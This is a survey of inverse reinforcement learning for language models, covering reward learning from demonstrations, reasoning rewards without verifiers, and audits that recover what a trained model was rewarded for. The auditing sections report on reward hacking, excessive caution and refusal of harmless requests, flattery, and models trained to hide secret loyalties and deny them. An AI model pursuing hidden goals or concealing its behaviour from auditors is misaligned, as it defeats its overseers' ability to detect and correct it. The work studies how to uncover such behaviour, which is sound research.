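They tested this with demonstrations by GPT-4, using the small models GPT-2 for harmlessness and Gemma 2B for helpfulness. A reward model picked the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model, and public reward models scored the choices. The new classifier did better than classifiers trained on the experts' own texts. GPT-4 then compared its choices with two alternatives:

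| Classifier's choices compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness: the fine-tuned model without selection | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Harmlessness: choices by a reward model trained on comparisons | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Helpfulness: the fine-tuned model without selection | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Helpfulness: choices by a reward model trained on comparisons | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

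A reward learned without comparisons thus did about as well as one trained on them. But GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers, so it may have favoured answers in its own style.

The solution also depends on what the model learns from SFT. If SFT raises the share of answers with lists from 30% to 85% but the share of correct answers only from 60% to 65%, the classifier gives a list 2.6 points and a correct answer 0.2. It would weight style even more heavily than a classifier trained on the experts' texts.

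Human comparisons are a stricter test because both answers in a pair often come from the same model and so have a similar style. In *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on only the preferred answer from each pair. Like the method of Wulfmeier and colleagues, theirs combines next-token prediction with a temporal-difference term, but it learns a separate probability distribution over the reward for each token. The preferred answer received the higher reward in 59% to 71% of new pairs, slightly more often than with a Bradley–Terry model in five of six tests.

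In five of the six tests, the accuracy is the same to two decimal places as that of a variant that did learn from the rejected answers. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the figures may not show what example answers achieve alone. If they did, they would be good evidence that example answers can teach quality.

Cai and colleagues also used their method to train Llama 2 directly on demonstrations. On general instructions, judges preferred the resulting model's answers in 58% of cases and an SFT model's in 35%. It also beat a model trained with DPO on pairs built by Sun and van der Schaar's approach, by 57% to 36%. In mathematics, it led the SFT model by only 47% to 43% and tied with the DPO model.

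### Training against the model's own answers

Updating the reward as the model improves can also reduce the influence of style. In the example, once the model uses lists as often as the experts do, lists no longer help the classifier tell their answers apart, so the reward for lists disappears and only the reward for being correct remains.

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), introduced by Zixiang Chen and colleagues in 2024, does this without a separate reward model. In each round, the current model πₜ answers every prompt in the SFT dataset. Training then applies the DPO loss, with πₜ as the starting model, the expert's answer as the preferred one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. The updated model writes the rejected answers for the next round. If the model's answers come to have the same distribution as the experts', the effects of the preferred and rejected answers cancel on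 average, and training stops changing the model.

Li and colleagues, also in 2024, kept a separate reward model. They look for the reward whose best policy makes the expert answers most probable, where "best" includes the usual KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. As in maximum-entropy IRL, the gradient raises the reward of the expert's answer and lowers the average reward of the policy's own. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

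1. Generate answers with the current policy, and train the reward model to score the experts' answers above them, using the Bradley–Terry loss.
2. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning against the updated reward, with the KL penalty.

This method follows the RLHF pipeline but uses expert answers in place of the answers raters preferred, and it updates the reward repeatedly. It assumes that the expert's answer is always better than the model's, which stops being true if the model surpasses the expert.

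Zeng and colleagues compared the two methods in their October 2026 review. Both started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already undergone SFT on the same dialogues. The scores come from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers are marked out of ten.

| | Starting model | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 5.37 | 6.16 | 3.29 |
| Alternating reward and policy updates | 5.37 | 6.33 | 6.60 |

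Both methods learned more from the example answers than SFT had, at least for one round. Like DPO, SPIN can shift probability to unseen answers, which might explain its collapse in the second round, but poor training settings might also be the cause. Five of the six researchers who developed the alternating method also co-wrote the review, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

### Demonstrations and comparisons in one objective

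In the usual sequence, the reward model never sees the example answers. They influence RLHF only through the model it starts from and the penalty for moving away from that model. Zeng and colleagues describe an alternative, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), that fits one reward to both kinds of data by maximising

c₁ × average log π\*(y | x) + c₂ × average log σ( R(x, y₊) − R(x, y₋) ).

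The first average covers the expert answers, and π\* is the best policy for the reward R. The second covers the human comparisons and is the ordinary reward-model objective. The weights c₁ and c₂ set how much each kind of data counts.

Training repeats the two steps of the alternating method but adds the human comparisons to step 1. When c₁ = 0, the policy's answers don't affect the reward, and the method reduces to standard RLHF. Replacing the reward with the policy's log-probabilities, as DPO does, turns the objective into the SFT loss plus the DPO loss, which developers can minimise without reinforcement learning.

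The comparisons also partly protect against rewarding style. When both answers in a pair use lists, raters' choices can teach the reward model about correctness but can't raise the reward it gives for using a list.

On RewardBench, adding demonstrations raised the reward model's average accuracy from 71.2% to 72.6%. Nearly all the gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%, while accuracy in the other categories changed by little more than a point. This experiment used the starting model's answers as the rejected ones, so it shows the benefit of mixing the data, not of updating the reward as the policy learns.

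Zeng and colleagues also report that AIHF produced the best policy across a range of tasks. They list DPO, several related methods and SPIN as the competing methods, but not standard RLHF with a separate reward model. Their starting model had already been through SFT. The results therefore support using demonstrations a second time, during reward learning, but they don't show that a joint objective can replace the usual sequence of stages.

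### A reward model for each kind of harm

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) applies reward learning from demonstrations to safety. Its method, DR-IRL, addresses two problems. Safety datasets contain many examples of common harms but few of rare ones, and a standard reward model treats easy and difficult prompts alike.

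To balance the data, the researchers took 1,000 harmful requests from each of seven categories, such as insults, crime and privacy. The language model itself wrote the demonstrations, each consisting of a few brief reasoning steps and then a refusal. Li and colleagues' method then learned a separate reward model for each category. This took 120 hours of GPU time, compared with 100 for a single reward model covering all seven.

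The policy learns with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. DR-IRL multiplies the result by a difficulty weight α, so that answer i counts for

α × (Rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation.

One factor in α depends on how much the sentences in the model's answer differ in meaning from those in the demonstration. If δ is this difference and δ̄ is its average over the category, the factor is σ(δ)/σ(δ̄). The other factor depends on the gap between the rewards of the answer and the demonstration, averaged over the category with and without outliers.

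The table shows some of the results. Jailbreak resistance is scored from 0 to 1 and measures how well the model withstands prompts designed to bypass its safety training. STAIR is a rival method that rewards safe reasoning steps.

| | Llama 3.1 8B: jailbreak resistance | Llama 3.1 8B: toxic prompts refused | Llama 3.1 8B: mathematics | Qwen2 7B: jailbreak resistance | Qwen2 7B: toxic prompts refused | Qwen2 7B: mathematics |
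|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.41 | 48% | 86% | 0.38 | 47% | 87% |
| SFT | 0.47 | 51% | 72% | 0.50 | 58% | 82% |
| GRPO, standard reward | 0.81 | 56% | 82% | 0.52 | 56% | 83% |
| GRPO, reward for each category | 0.89 | 68% | 87% | 0.60 | 72% | 87% |
| DR-IRL | 0.94 | 74% | 88% | 0.88 | 82% | 90% |
| STAIR | 0.88 | 70% | 88% | 0.85 | 81% | 86% |

DR-IRL made both models safer without reducing their scores in mathematics, factual questions or language understanding. Its lead over STAIR was often small, and STAIR did slightly better on another refusal test with Qwen2, scoring 99% to DR-IRL's 98.5%. DR-IRL raised Llama's refusal rate from 26% to 65% against an attack that disguises a harmful request and has the model reconstruct it.

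The reason the method works is less clear. The category rewards came with a new set of demonstrations, so better data may partly explain the improvement over standard GRPO. The difficulty weights also vary surprisingly little. If δ lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.3, the first factor can only range from 0.87 to 1.27, yet adding the weights raised Qwen2's jailbreak resistance from 0.60 to 0.88. The paper is also inconsistent about the weights' purpose. It says in one place that a larger weight indicates an easier example, but elsewhere that training concentrates on the hardest ones. The formula gives more weight to answers that differ more from the demonstration.

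The objection about style applies here too. Cheng and colleagues report that their reward models scored the demonstrated refusal above the model's own reply in 91% of pairs, but all the demonstrations follow the same format, so a reward model could do this by recognising the format. The improved refusal rates are better evidence that the rewards capture something about safety. But a model that learns from refusals alone may start to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, and none of the usefulness tests was designed to detect this.

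### Use by leading laboratories

None of these studies documents a leading laboratory using the methods to train a released model. Wulfmeier and colleagues had access to Google's models and training systems, but they describe their work as an investigation and leave practical application to future work. Some of the researchers behind DR-IRL work at Alibaba, which develops Qwen, but they tested the method on already released versions of Qwen and Llama. Zeng and colleagues' review still presents SFT followed by RLHF as the standard process. Laboratories don't publish every detail of their training, so they may use some of these methods without saying so.

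## Language models: learning to reason from expert solutions

Language models learn reasoning best when a program, called a verifier, can check their answers automatically. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, the verifier scores the answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and reinforcement learning makes successful reasoning more likely. This method suits mathematics and programming, but no program can check a financial analysis or a poem. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, point out that such tasks often have plenty of expert examples, such as highly rated answers on question-and-answer websites.

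SFT on these examples teaches a model to write the expert's answer but not how to find it, because experts rarely publish the false starts that led them there. A model that reasons first can reach the same answer a to a question q through many different chains of reasoning z. The probability that it gives this answer is

π(a | q) = Σ π(z, a | q), with the sum running over every possible z.

Maximising this directly is impractical because the sum has too many terms. Reinforcement learning avoids the sum by sampling some reasoning and scoring the answer it leads to, but it needs a reward. Three recent methods learn this reward from expert solutions.

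### A critic that compares two answers

Cai and colleagues' method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), trains one language model to play two roles. As the policy, the model answers questions. As the critic, it sees one of those answers next to the expert's, with nothing to show which is which, and tries to pick out the expert's. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy reasons about each question and answers it 16 times.
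2. The critic reasons about each pair of answers, then picks one or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns 1 point for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie. The policy earns 1 point if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie.
4. Reinforcement learning with GRPO updates the model in both roles at once.

This method is adversarial imitation with a reasoning model in place of the usual classifier. The critic compares two answers and can declare a tie. If it saw one answer at a time, it could only guess once the policy matched the expert. Guessing earns 0.5 points on average and a tie earns 0.55, so the critic should declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. In one experiment, it ended up declaring ties about 70% of the time.

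Half of the critic's examples come from earlier in training. Without them, the policy kept returning to earlier exploits that the critic no longer detected, until the critic labeled every pair a tie and the policy stopped learning.

Cai and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, removing one of these features at a time. With the full method, the model solved 41.3% of problems. Accuracy fell to 35.4% without the old examples, 35.9% when the critic didn't reason, 36.9% when it received single answers, 38.6% without ties and 39.4% with separate models for the two roles. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the last two drops could be due to chance.

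### How close RARO came to a verifier

The researchers tested RARO on three tasks, using Qwen2.5 models that had not been trained to reason. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert solutions. The second task, DeepMath, is a large collection of math problems. The third was writing poetry, where the expert answers were published poems and GPT-5 judged whether the model's poem was better.

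| | Original model | Best alternative without a verifier | RARO | Trained with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B model: correct | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7B model: correct | 44.2% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7B model: preferred to the published poem | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

The gains over the best alternative are 13.7, 8.2 and 19.1 percentage points. The best alternative was SFT for Countdown and poetry, and for DeepMath it was a method that rewards reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable. That method scored only 2.2% on Countdown, where many different answers are correct, and barely improved the poems.

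RARO closed about four fifths of the gap between the best alternative and the verifier on Countdown, but only about half on DeepMath. The critic can check a Countdown answer with simple arithmetic, but it may have to solve a DeepMath problem to identify the correct answer.

The Countdown model also learned to search. Given 19, 11, 48 and 6, it tried 19 wrong combinations before finding 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). Its accuracy rose from 33% with a 256-token limit to 61% with a 4,096-token limit, while the SFT model's accuracy stayed at 41% whatever the limit.

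The researchers withheld an available verifier in the two mathematical tests. DeepMath's expert examples are just final answers, so a program could have compared the policy's answers with them. The researchers also used performance on separate validation questions to choose which saved version of each model to report. Without a reliable way to measure performance, it would be harder to know when to stop training. This matters for poetry, where quality rose overall but fluctuated during training.

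### Rewards for individual tokens

RARO's critic gives one verdict per answer. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces R-AIRL, a method designed to learn a reward that also shows where the reasoning goes wrong. It learns from experts' written reasoning as well as their answers. A classifier assigns each token in a solution a probability D that it belongs to a good solution. The token's reward is log D − log(1 − D), as in adversarial imitation.

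In the first version of the method, the classifier learned to separate the expert's solutions from the policy's, which could reward style instead of quality. The revised version labels the solutions differently:

- **Good:** the expert's solutions, and any by the policy that reach the same final answer as the expert.
- **Bad:** the policy's other solutions, and copies of the expert's with a mistake added, such as a changed number or a plus sign turned into a minus.

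Both groups now contain text by the expert and by the policy, so recognising the author is no longer enough.

The classifier can score every token, every 15th token or only the last one. In all three cases, R-AIRL averages the rewards over the solution and gives every token the same credit when it updates the policy. Even a reward for every token therefore doesn't show which step the policy should change.

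The next table gives the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with solutions written by people.

| Share of GSM8K problems solved | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| First version: SFT | 67% | 55% |
| First version: learned reward, every token | 71% | 49% |
| First version: verifier | 88% | 73% |
| Revised version: SFT | 70% | 67% |
| Revised version: learned reward, every token | 38% | 65% |
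| Revised version: learned reward, every 15th token | 79% | 68% |
| Revised version: learned reward, last token | 86% | 81% |

In the first version, the verifier scored 17 to 29 points higher than the learned reward across four models. The revised method, which scores only the last token, nearly matches the earlier verifier result for Qwen and exceeds it for Llama. But Llama's result with SFT alone also improved by about 12 points, so other parts of the set-up must have changed too. The learned reward may still do worse than a verifier would under the new conditions.

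The revised method also comes close to using a verifier. A GSM8K verifier compares the model's final number with a reference answer, and R-AIRL makes the same comparison to label the policy's solutions. It therefore needs tasks where a program can match final answers, which excludes writing poetry, for example. An ordinary verifier would also work on most of the tasks that qualify.

Fanconi and colleagues also tested R-AIRL on medical questions and on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. Across the three datasets, R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, using the best of the three densities for each. The four gains outside GSM8K were only 1.7 to 2.5 points, about the margin of error.

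### Guided cost learning for text

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts guided cost learning to train a *process reward model*, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution. As in the robot version, each sampled solution τ gets an importance weight, exp(R(τ)) / π(τ), where R(τ) is the sum of the solution's token rewards and π(τ) is the product of the policy's probabilities for those tokens.

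For text, a difference in length alone can make these weights extremely uneven. Suppose two solutions have the same total reward, but one has 500 tokens and the other 600, and the policy gave each token a probability of 90%. The longer solution then gets about 38,000 times the weight of the shorter one.

Wu and colleagues describe rePIRL as learning from expert solutions alone, but their published algorithm also uses an outcome reward, which depends on whether the final answer is correct. It repeats four steps:

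1. The policy writes four solutions to each problem, and a verifier checks them.
2. The correct ones join the expert solutions, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote. The incorrect ones receive importance weights.
3. The reward model learns to raise the average token reward of the first group and lower the weighted average of the second.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the outcome reward plus 0.05 or 0.1 times the learned reward.

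The researchers sorted the solutions this way because training had been unstable in early experiments. The verifier thus helps train the reward model and supplies the main part of the policy's reward.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and two coding benchmarks. PRIME, a rival method, derives rewards for each step from the outcome reward.

| | Qwen2.5 3B: mathematics | Qwen2.5 3B: coding | Qwen3 4B: mathematics | Qwen3 4B: coding |
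|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.4% | 22.5% | 30.5% | 34.0% |
| Behaviour cloning | 20.6% | 21.4% | 25.7% | 31.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 31.7% | 24.1% | 38.4% | 35.5% |
| PRIME | 29.9% | 25.2% | 39.3% | 31.1% |
| rePIRL | 33.5% | 27.7% | 41.6% | 39.8% |

Training on copies of Claude's solutions made both models worse, while rePIRL scored 1.8 to 4.3 points higher than training on the outcome reward alone. Wu and colleagues give the smaller model's gain in mathematics as 2.8 points, but the averages in their table differ by 1.8. Most of that 1.8-point gain comes from AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, where the model solved three instead of one. The larger model's gains are spread more evenly across the benchmarks.

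### Data, cost and distance from a verifier

| | RARO | R-AIRL (revised) | rePIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Expert answers | Expert reasoning, with final answers that a program can match | Expert solutions and a verifier |
| Learned reward | One verdict per answer | Last token, every 15th or every token | Every token |
| Extra model to train | None | Classifier | Reward model |
| Accuracy compared with training on a verifier's reward | 3 to 10 points lower | 17 to 29 points lower in the first version | 2 to 4 points higher, but also uses the verifier |

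Of the three methods, RARO needs the least information and is the only one that could be used for poetry without changes. Each training step took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath than with a verifier. RARO also needed more steps, because the critic has to learn to judge before its feedback can improve the policy. R-AIRL takes more compute than SFT, because it alternates between training the classifier and the policy. With rePIRL, training the smaller model on mathematics took 13.3 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 14.6 hours with PRIME.

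If a verifier is available, there is little reason to replace it with RARO or R-AIRL. Adding a learned reward to the verifier, as rePIRL does, may still help on problems the model almost never solves, where nearly every attempt scores zero. Wu and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had initially failed. Accuracy hardly changed for a long time with the outcome reward, but improved early with the learned reward.

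### Correctness or resemblance

A learned reward could measure how correct a solution is or only how much it resembles the expert's. Wu and colleagues tested their learned reward by freezing it and using it to train a new policy on a different set of mathematics problems, with no outcome reward. The policy did about as well as one trained with a verifier. This is good evidence that the reward tracks correctness, but the reward model had learned from solutions that a verifier had sorted. The researchers also had to add a reward for correct formatting to discourage the policy from exploiting flaws in the learned reward.

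The evidence for R-AIRL is more mixed. In the first version, the correlation between a solution's reward and its correctness was only 0.14 to 0.33, depending on the model. The reward correlated less with formatting features, though for one Llama model the difference was small (0.29 compared with 0.33). Without the added mistakes, Llama 3.1 8B solved 31% of problems instead of 49%, which suggests that the mistakes helped the classifier attend to content. In the revised version, the learned reward sometimes kept rising during training while accuracy did not, especially when the classifier scored more tokens.

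A reward that tracks correctness should also identify the best of several solutions by the same model, which are similar in style. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 solutions, instead of one at random, raised accuracy in 26 of 27 tests of R-AIRL. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the Qwen model that had fallen to 38% on GSM8K, but that model still did worse than SFT. Taking the most common answer among the 16, which requires no reward, did better than choosing by reward in 13 of 18 comparisons. Weighting each solution's vote by its reward usually did slightly better still.

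Rewards trained on one dataset also helped to choose solutions on the others. But for GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, the reported gains from the medical reward match, to one decimal place, those from the reward trained on the task itself. This happens with both models tested, so the table may contain copying errors.

R-AIRL did better at finding mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues took correct GSM8K solutions, inserted one error into each, and looked for the largest drop in reward from one token to the next. When the classifier scored every token, the largest drop was within one token of the error in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. They also report 86% success within seven tokens, but chance alone would give 56%. The inserted errors were swapped operators and changed numbers, much like those the classifier had trained on, so a model's own mistakes could be harder to find.

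RARO's critic can help choose between answers even though it is never told which answers are correct during training. Cai and colleagues held knockout tournaments among 16 of the policy's answers, with the critic as judge and no expert answer for comparison. Accuracy rose from 58% to 68% on DeepMath with the 7B model, and from 54% to 75% on Countdown. Some of this ability may come from the critic's instructions to decide which answer is correct, and from what the model already knew about mathematics.

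In poetry, the only task in the three studies without a verifier, the tournaments made little difference. GPT-5 still preferred the 7B model's poem to the published one 25% of the time, and the average score rose only from 77 to 79 out of 100. The 16 poems may have been too similar for the choice to matter, or the critic may have learned to recognise a published poem without learning what makes one poem better than another. Cai and colleagues add that it is hard to extract a stable set of criteria from the critic, which may prefer very different answers at different points in training.

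## Inferring what a trained language model was rewarded for

IRL can also treat a trained language model as the demonstrator and try to recover the reward that shaped its behaviour, so that people can inspect that reward. RLHF sometimes rewards things developers never intended, such as padding or flattery. These are hard to spot in a reward model because it is a neural network, and outsiders usually can't examine the reward model at all.

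The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the model before and after RLHF, then trains a reward model to score the later answers above the earlier ones. Like the classifier in adversarial imitation, the reward model learns the ratio of each answer's probability under the later version to its probability under the earlier one. If RLHF found the best policy for a reward R with penalty strength β, the logarithm of this ratio is R/β plus a term that depends only on the prompt, as in the derivation of DPO.

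For example, if RLHF raises one answer's probability from 5% to 50% and lowers another's from 50% to 5%, their values of R/β differ by ln 100, or about 4.6. Their rewards differ by 0.46 if β was 0.1 and by 0.92 if β was 0.2, and the answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

In practice, training stops short of the best policy, so an audit recovers what the model learned, which may differ from what the reward favoured. If the reward model gives high scores to strange text that RLHF never found, the language model's answers won't reveal the flaw. Side effects of training that earned no reward will look like part of the reward. The auditor also needs the earlier version of the model, which companies often don't release.

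### Recovering a known toxicity reward

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used RLHF to make the models less toxic, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a new reward, a weighted sum of the model's internal features, using a maximum-margin method designed to score non-toxic text well above toxic text. Because they knew the original reward, they could check the new one against it.

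On 500 online comments, half of them toxic, the recovered reward reportedly matched human labels 84.2% of the time for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. The breakdown in the paper's appendix implies lower figures, 74.6% and 84.6%. The smaller model's reward recognised almost all the non-toxic comments but only half of the toxic ones.

An audit depends more on agreement with the original reward. For the larger model, the recovered reward agreed with the original in 72.0% of cases on whether a comment was toxic. This is only a modest success, because another recovered reward that labelled every comment non-toxic agreed in 64.2%.

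The demonstrations also seem to have been unrealistically good. Joselowitz and colleagues describe fitting the reward to 1,500 labelled comments, as a stand-in for the outputs of a perfectly trained model. This makes the test close to ordinary toxicity classification. They used a model's own outputs in a simpler experiment, where the 70-million-parameter model completed short sentences with an adjective. RLHF cut toxic adjectives from 151 in 500 outputs to none, and the recovered reward then classified about 80% of sentences correctly.

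The researchers also used the recovered rewards to retrain the earlier versions of the models. The table shows how often the models continued a set of risky prompts with toxic text.

| | 70M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| RLHF with the original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| RLHF with the recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| RLHF with a reward recovered from a failed run | 16.5% | 23.6% |

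The recovered reward worked as well as the original for the smaller model. The larger model is a poor test of the recovered reward, because even the original reward barely reduced that model's toxicity.

The last row comes from runs in which RLHF hardly changed the models' outputs. The two versions' answers were too similar to infer a reward from, and training the smaller model on the result made it more toxic. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest that IRL could therefore help diagnose failed RLHF, although comparing the toxicity of the outputs directly would also show the failure.

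The researchers saved the reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of these rewards classified comments about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. It is a problem for an auditor, who wants to know which reward the model was trained on.

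### A distribution over rewards

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), from the same group at Imperial College London, uses Bayesian IRL to make this uncertainty explicit. The reward is again a weighted sum w · f(y) of the model's internal features, and the prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero. Each pair of outputs updates the distribution over the weights through the Bradley–Terry model, with the output from after RLHF treated as preferred. The exact updated distribution is too hard to compute, so the method approximates it with a separate bell curve for each weight.

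The models had between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, and the known reward was again a toxicity classifier. For the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, the average recovered reward scored the post-RLHF output above the pre-RLHF output in 77% of pairs, and a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one 92% of the time. In a second test, with a reward for helpfulness, it scored the post-RLHF output higher in 73% of pairs.

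Most of the pairs probably contained two harmless texts, since only 12% to 26% of the smaller models' outputs were toxic before RLHF, even on high-risk prompts. The recovered reward can distinguish such texts only by other differences between the two versions, including any change in style.

Bou and colleagues split their data into five rounds and used the result of each round as the prior for the next. They measured the remaining uncertainty by the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which falls as the range of plausible weights narrows. For Llama 3.2 1B, it was −196 with a single round and −897 after five. They conclude that the rounds greatly reduce the ambiguity about the reward.

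That conclusion is too strong. Llama 3.2 1B represents text with 2,048 features. If each has one weight, the drop is equivalent to reducing the standard deviation of every weight by only about 16%. The method would also become more certain with meaningless data. Each pair increases the precision of a weight (one divided by its variance) by the average of

α² d² p(1 − p),

where α is a constant that scales the reward, d is the difference between the two outputs in that feature and p is the predicted probability of preferring the first. This is never negative, and it is the same whichever output is labelled as preferred. The range of plausible weights would therefore narrow even if someone labelled the pairs at random.

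Training a model on the recovered reward is a better test than accuracy on pairs. With the reward from the first round, Llama 3.2 1B learned to avoid toxic words by writing meaningless fragments. With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the original reward. The extra rounds improved the reward even though accuracy on pairs barely changed, from 76.0% after one round to 75.2% after five.

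### Knowing when not to trust the reward

The distribution also gives an uncertainty for the score of each text. If σᵢ is the standard deviation of weight i, the variance of the score is

Σ σᵢ² fᵢ(y)².

Suppose the data have reduced the standard deviation of the weight on insults to 0.1, but the standard deviation of the weight on medicine is still 1 because hardly any text mentioned medicine. If a text has a value of 2 for insults and 0 for medicine, the variance of its score is 0.04. If its value for medicine is also 2, the variance rises to 4.04, so the auditor knows not to rely on the score.

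Bou and colleagues tested this by inserting irrelevant keywords into some prompts. When they compared a random output from a prompt with keywords to one from a prompt without, the variance was higher for the first 86% to 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Using the average reward instead gave 63% to 71%, and using a toxicity classifier gave 55% to 58%.

They also found a correlation of 0.989 between the variance and a text's distance from the training data. This is less informative, since both are essentially weighted sums of squared features and would rise together even if the recovered reward were wrong. The variance can be used to detect unusual text, but not a hidden goal that appears in ordinary-looking answers or a mistake in the assumed model of behaviour.

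In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the ambiguity by giving more weight to pairs that the recovered reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. A model trained on the resulting reward produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the original reward.

Patel and colleagues' results also show that a reward can classify text well without resembling the original. On a distance measure that ignores differences in scale, where 0 is a perfect match, the version that best separated toxic from non-toxic text was further from the original reward (0.82) than standard maximum-entropy IRL was (0.71). The closest version (0.63) used toxicity labels to find its mistakes, so the auditor would already have to know what the reward was about. The researchers acknowledge that their recovered reward is specialised to detoxification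 and may miss the model's other preferences.

### Larger models and unintended rewards

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and to five existing reward models, which cover qualities such as helpfulness and safety. It trained a new reward model to tell one answer generated after RLHF from four generated before it. The new reward model agreed with the original on 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs. GPT-4 preferred the answers of models trained on the recovered rewards to those of the original RLHF models in 46% to 49% of cases, so the two sets of models performed almost equally well.

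The researchers then looked for reward hacking inside the recovered reward. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's activity into many features with only a few active at once, to split each score into contributions from separate features. They collected examples of known hacks and flagged features that contributed far more to the reward than usual on those examples. They flagged 22 features for excessive length, which were linked to habits like restating points and adding needless caveats, and 19 for excessive caution.

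Training against the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This can help developers correct a problem they already know about. Beigi and colleagues write that the method finds the features without being told what to look for, but it needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hack, which they acknowledge makes it less useful for hacks nobody has anticipated.

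*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) describes a more open-ended search. A language model reads answers from successive stages of training and proposes objectives in plain English, and the method keeps those that best explain the reward scores. One test used a public reward model intended to promote helpfulness. The method found an unintended objective, such as being more permissive about illegal acts, in 58.8% of 34 trials, compared with 44.1% when checking a fixed list of 15 objectives.

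This method is given the reward scores and doesn't have to infer them from behaviour, so it isn't IRL. It also uses several saved versions of the model, whereas the IRL audits above use only the first and last. When the researchers limited it to those two, it found the problem in one of four trials instead of three.

### Objectives hidden on purpose

In all the IRL audits above, the researchers recovered a reward they already knew, using prompts chosen to suit it. Finding an unknown goal is harder. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour.

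An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its trained behaviour. When the investigator could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by using another language model to write varied openings for the investigated model to continue. The improvement largely disappeared for models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

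The benchmark included no tools that used IRL, so it doesn't show how well IRL would do. But an IRL audit would also have difficulty finding prompts that bring out the behaviour. If a model shows a secret loyalty on one prompt in 1,000, a random sample of 2,000 prompts has a 14% chance of missing it. On average the sample would contain two examples, which would hardly affect a reward fitted to all 2,000. IRL is better suited to checking a specific suspicion, because the auditor can then choose prompts likely to reveal the suspected behaviour.

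Other methods examine the model's internal states. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes adding a second persona that shares the model's internal states and reports on its answers. This method detected reward hacking with 96% accuracy in a 70-billion-parameter model trained to conceal it. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports finding features linked to three planted objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand, in Mistral and Qwen models. Suppressing these features stopped the behaviour, but the researchers used prompts they already knew would trigger it.

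### When an agent's actions don't reflect its goals

Language models that act as agents raise a further problem, because they may choose badly for reasons unrelated to their goals. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a model with about 20 billion parameters, in a small maze where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The study used a version of maximum-entropy IRL that looks one move ahead to infer how much the model valued each position.

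The inferred values predicted only 45.2% of the model's moves in new positions, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. The same method recovered much more when the researchers fitted it to the moves of a perfect planner, so the model's inconsistency probably partly explains the low figure.

In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then tried to move into the wall anyway. This move leaves the agent where it is, so this form of IRL treats it as evidence that the model values staying there.
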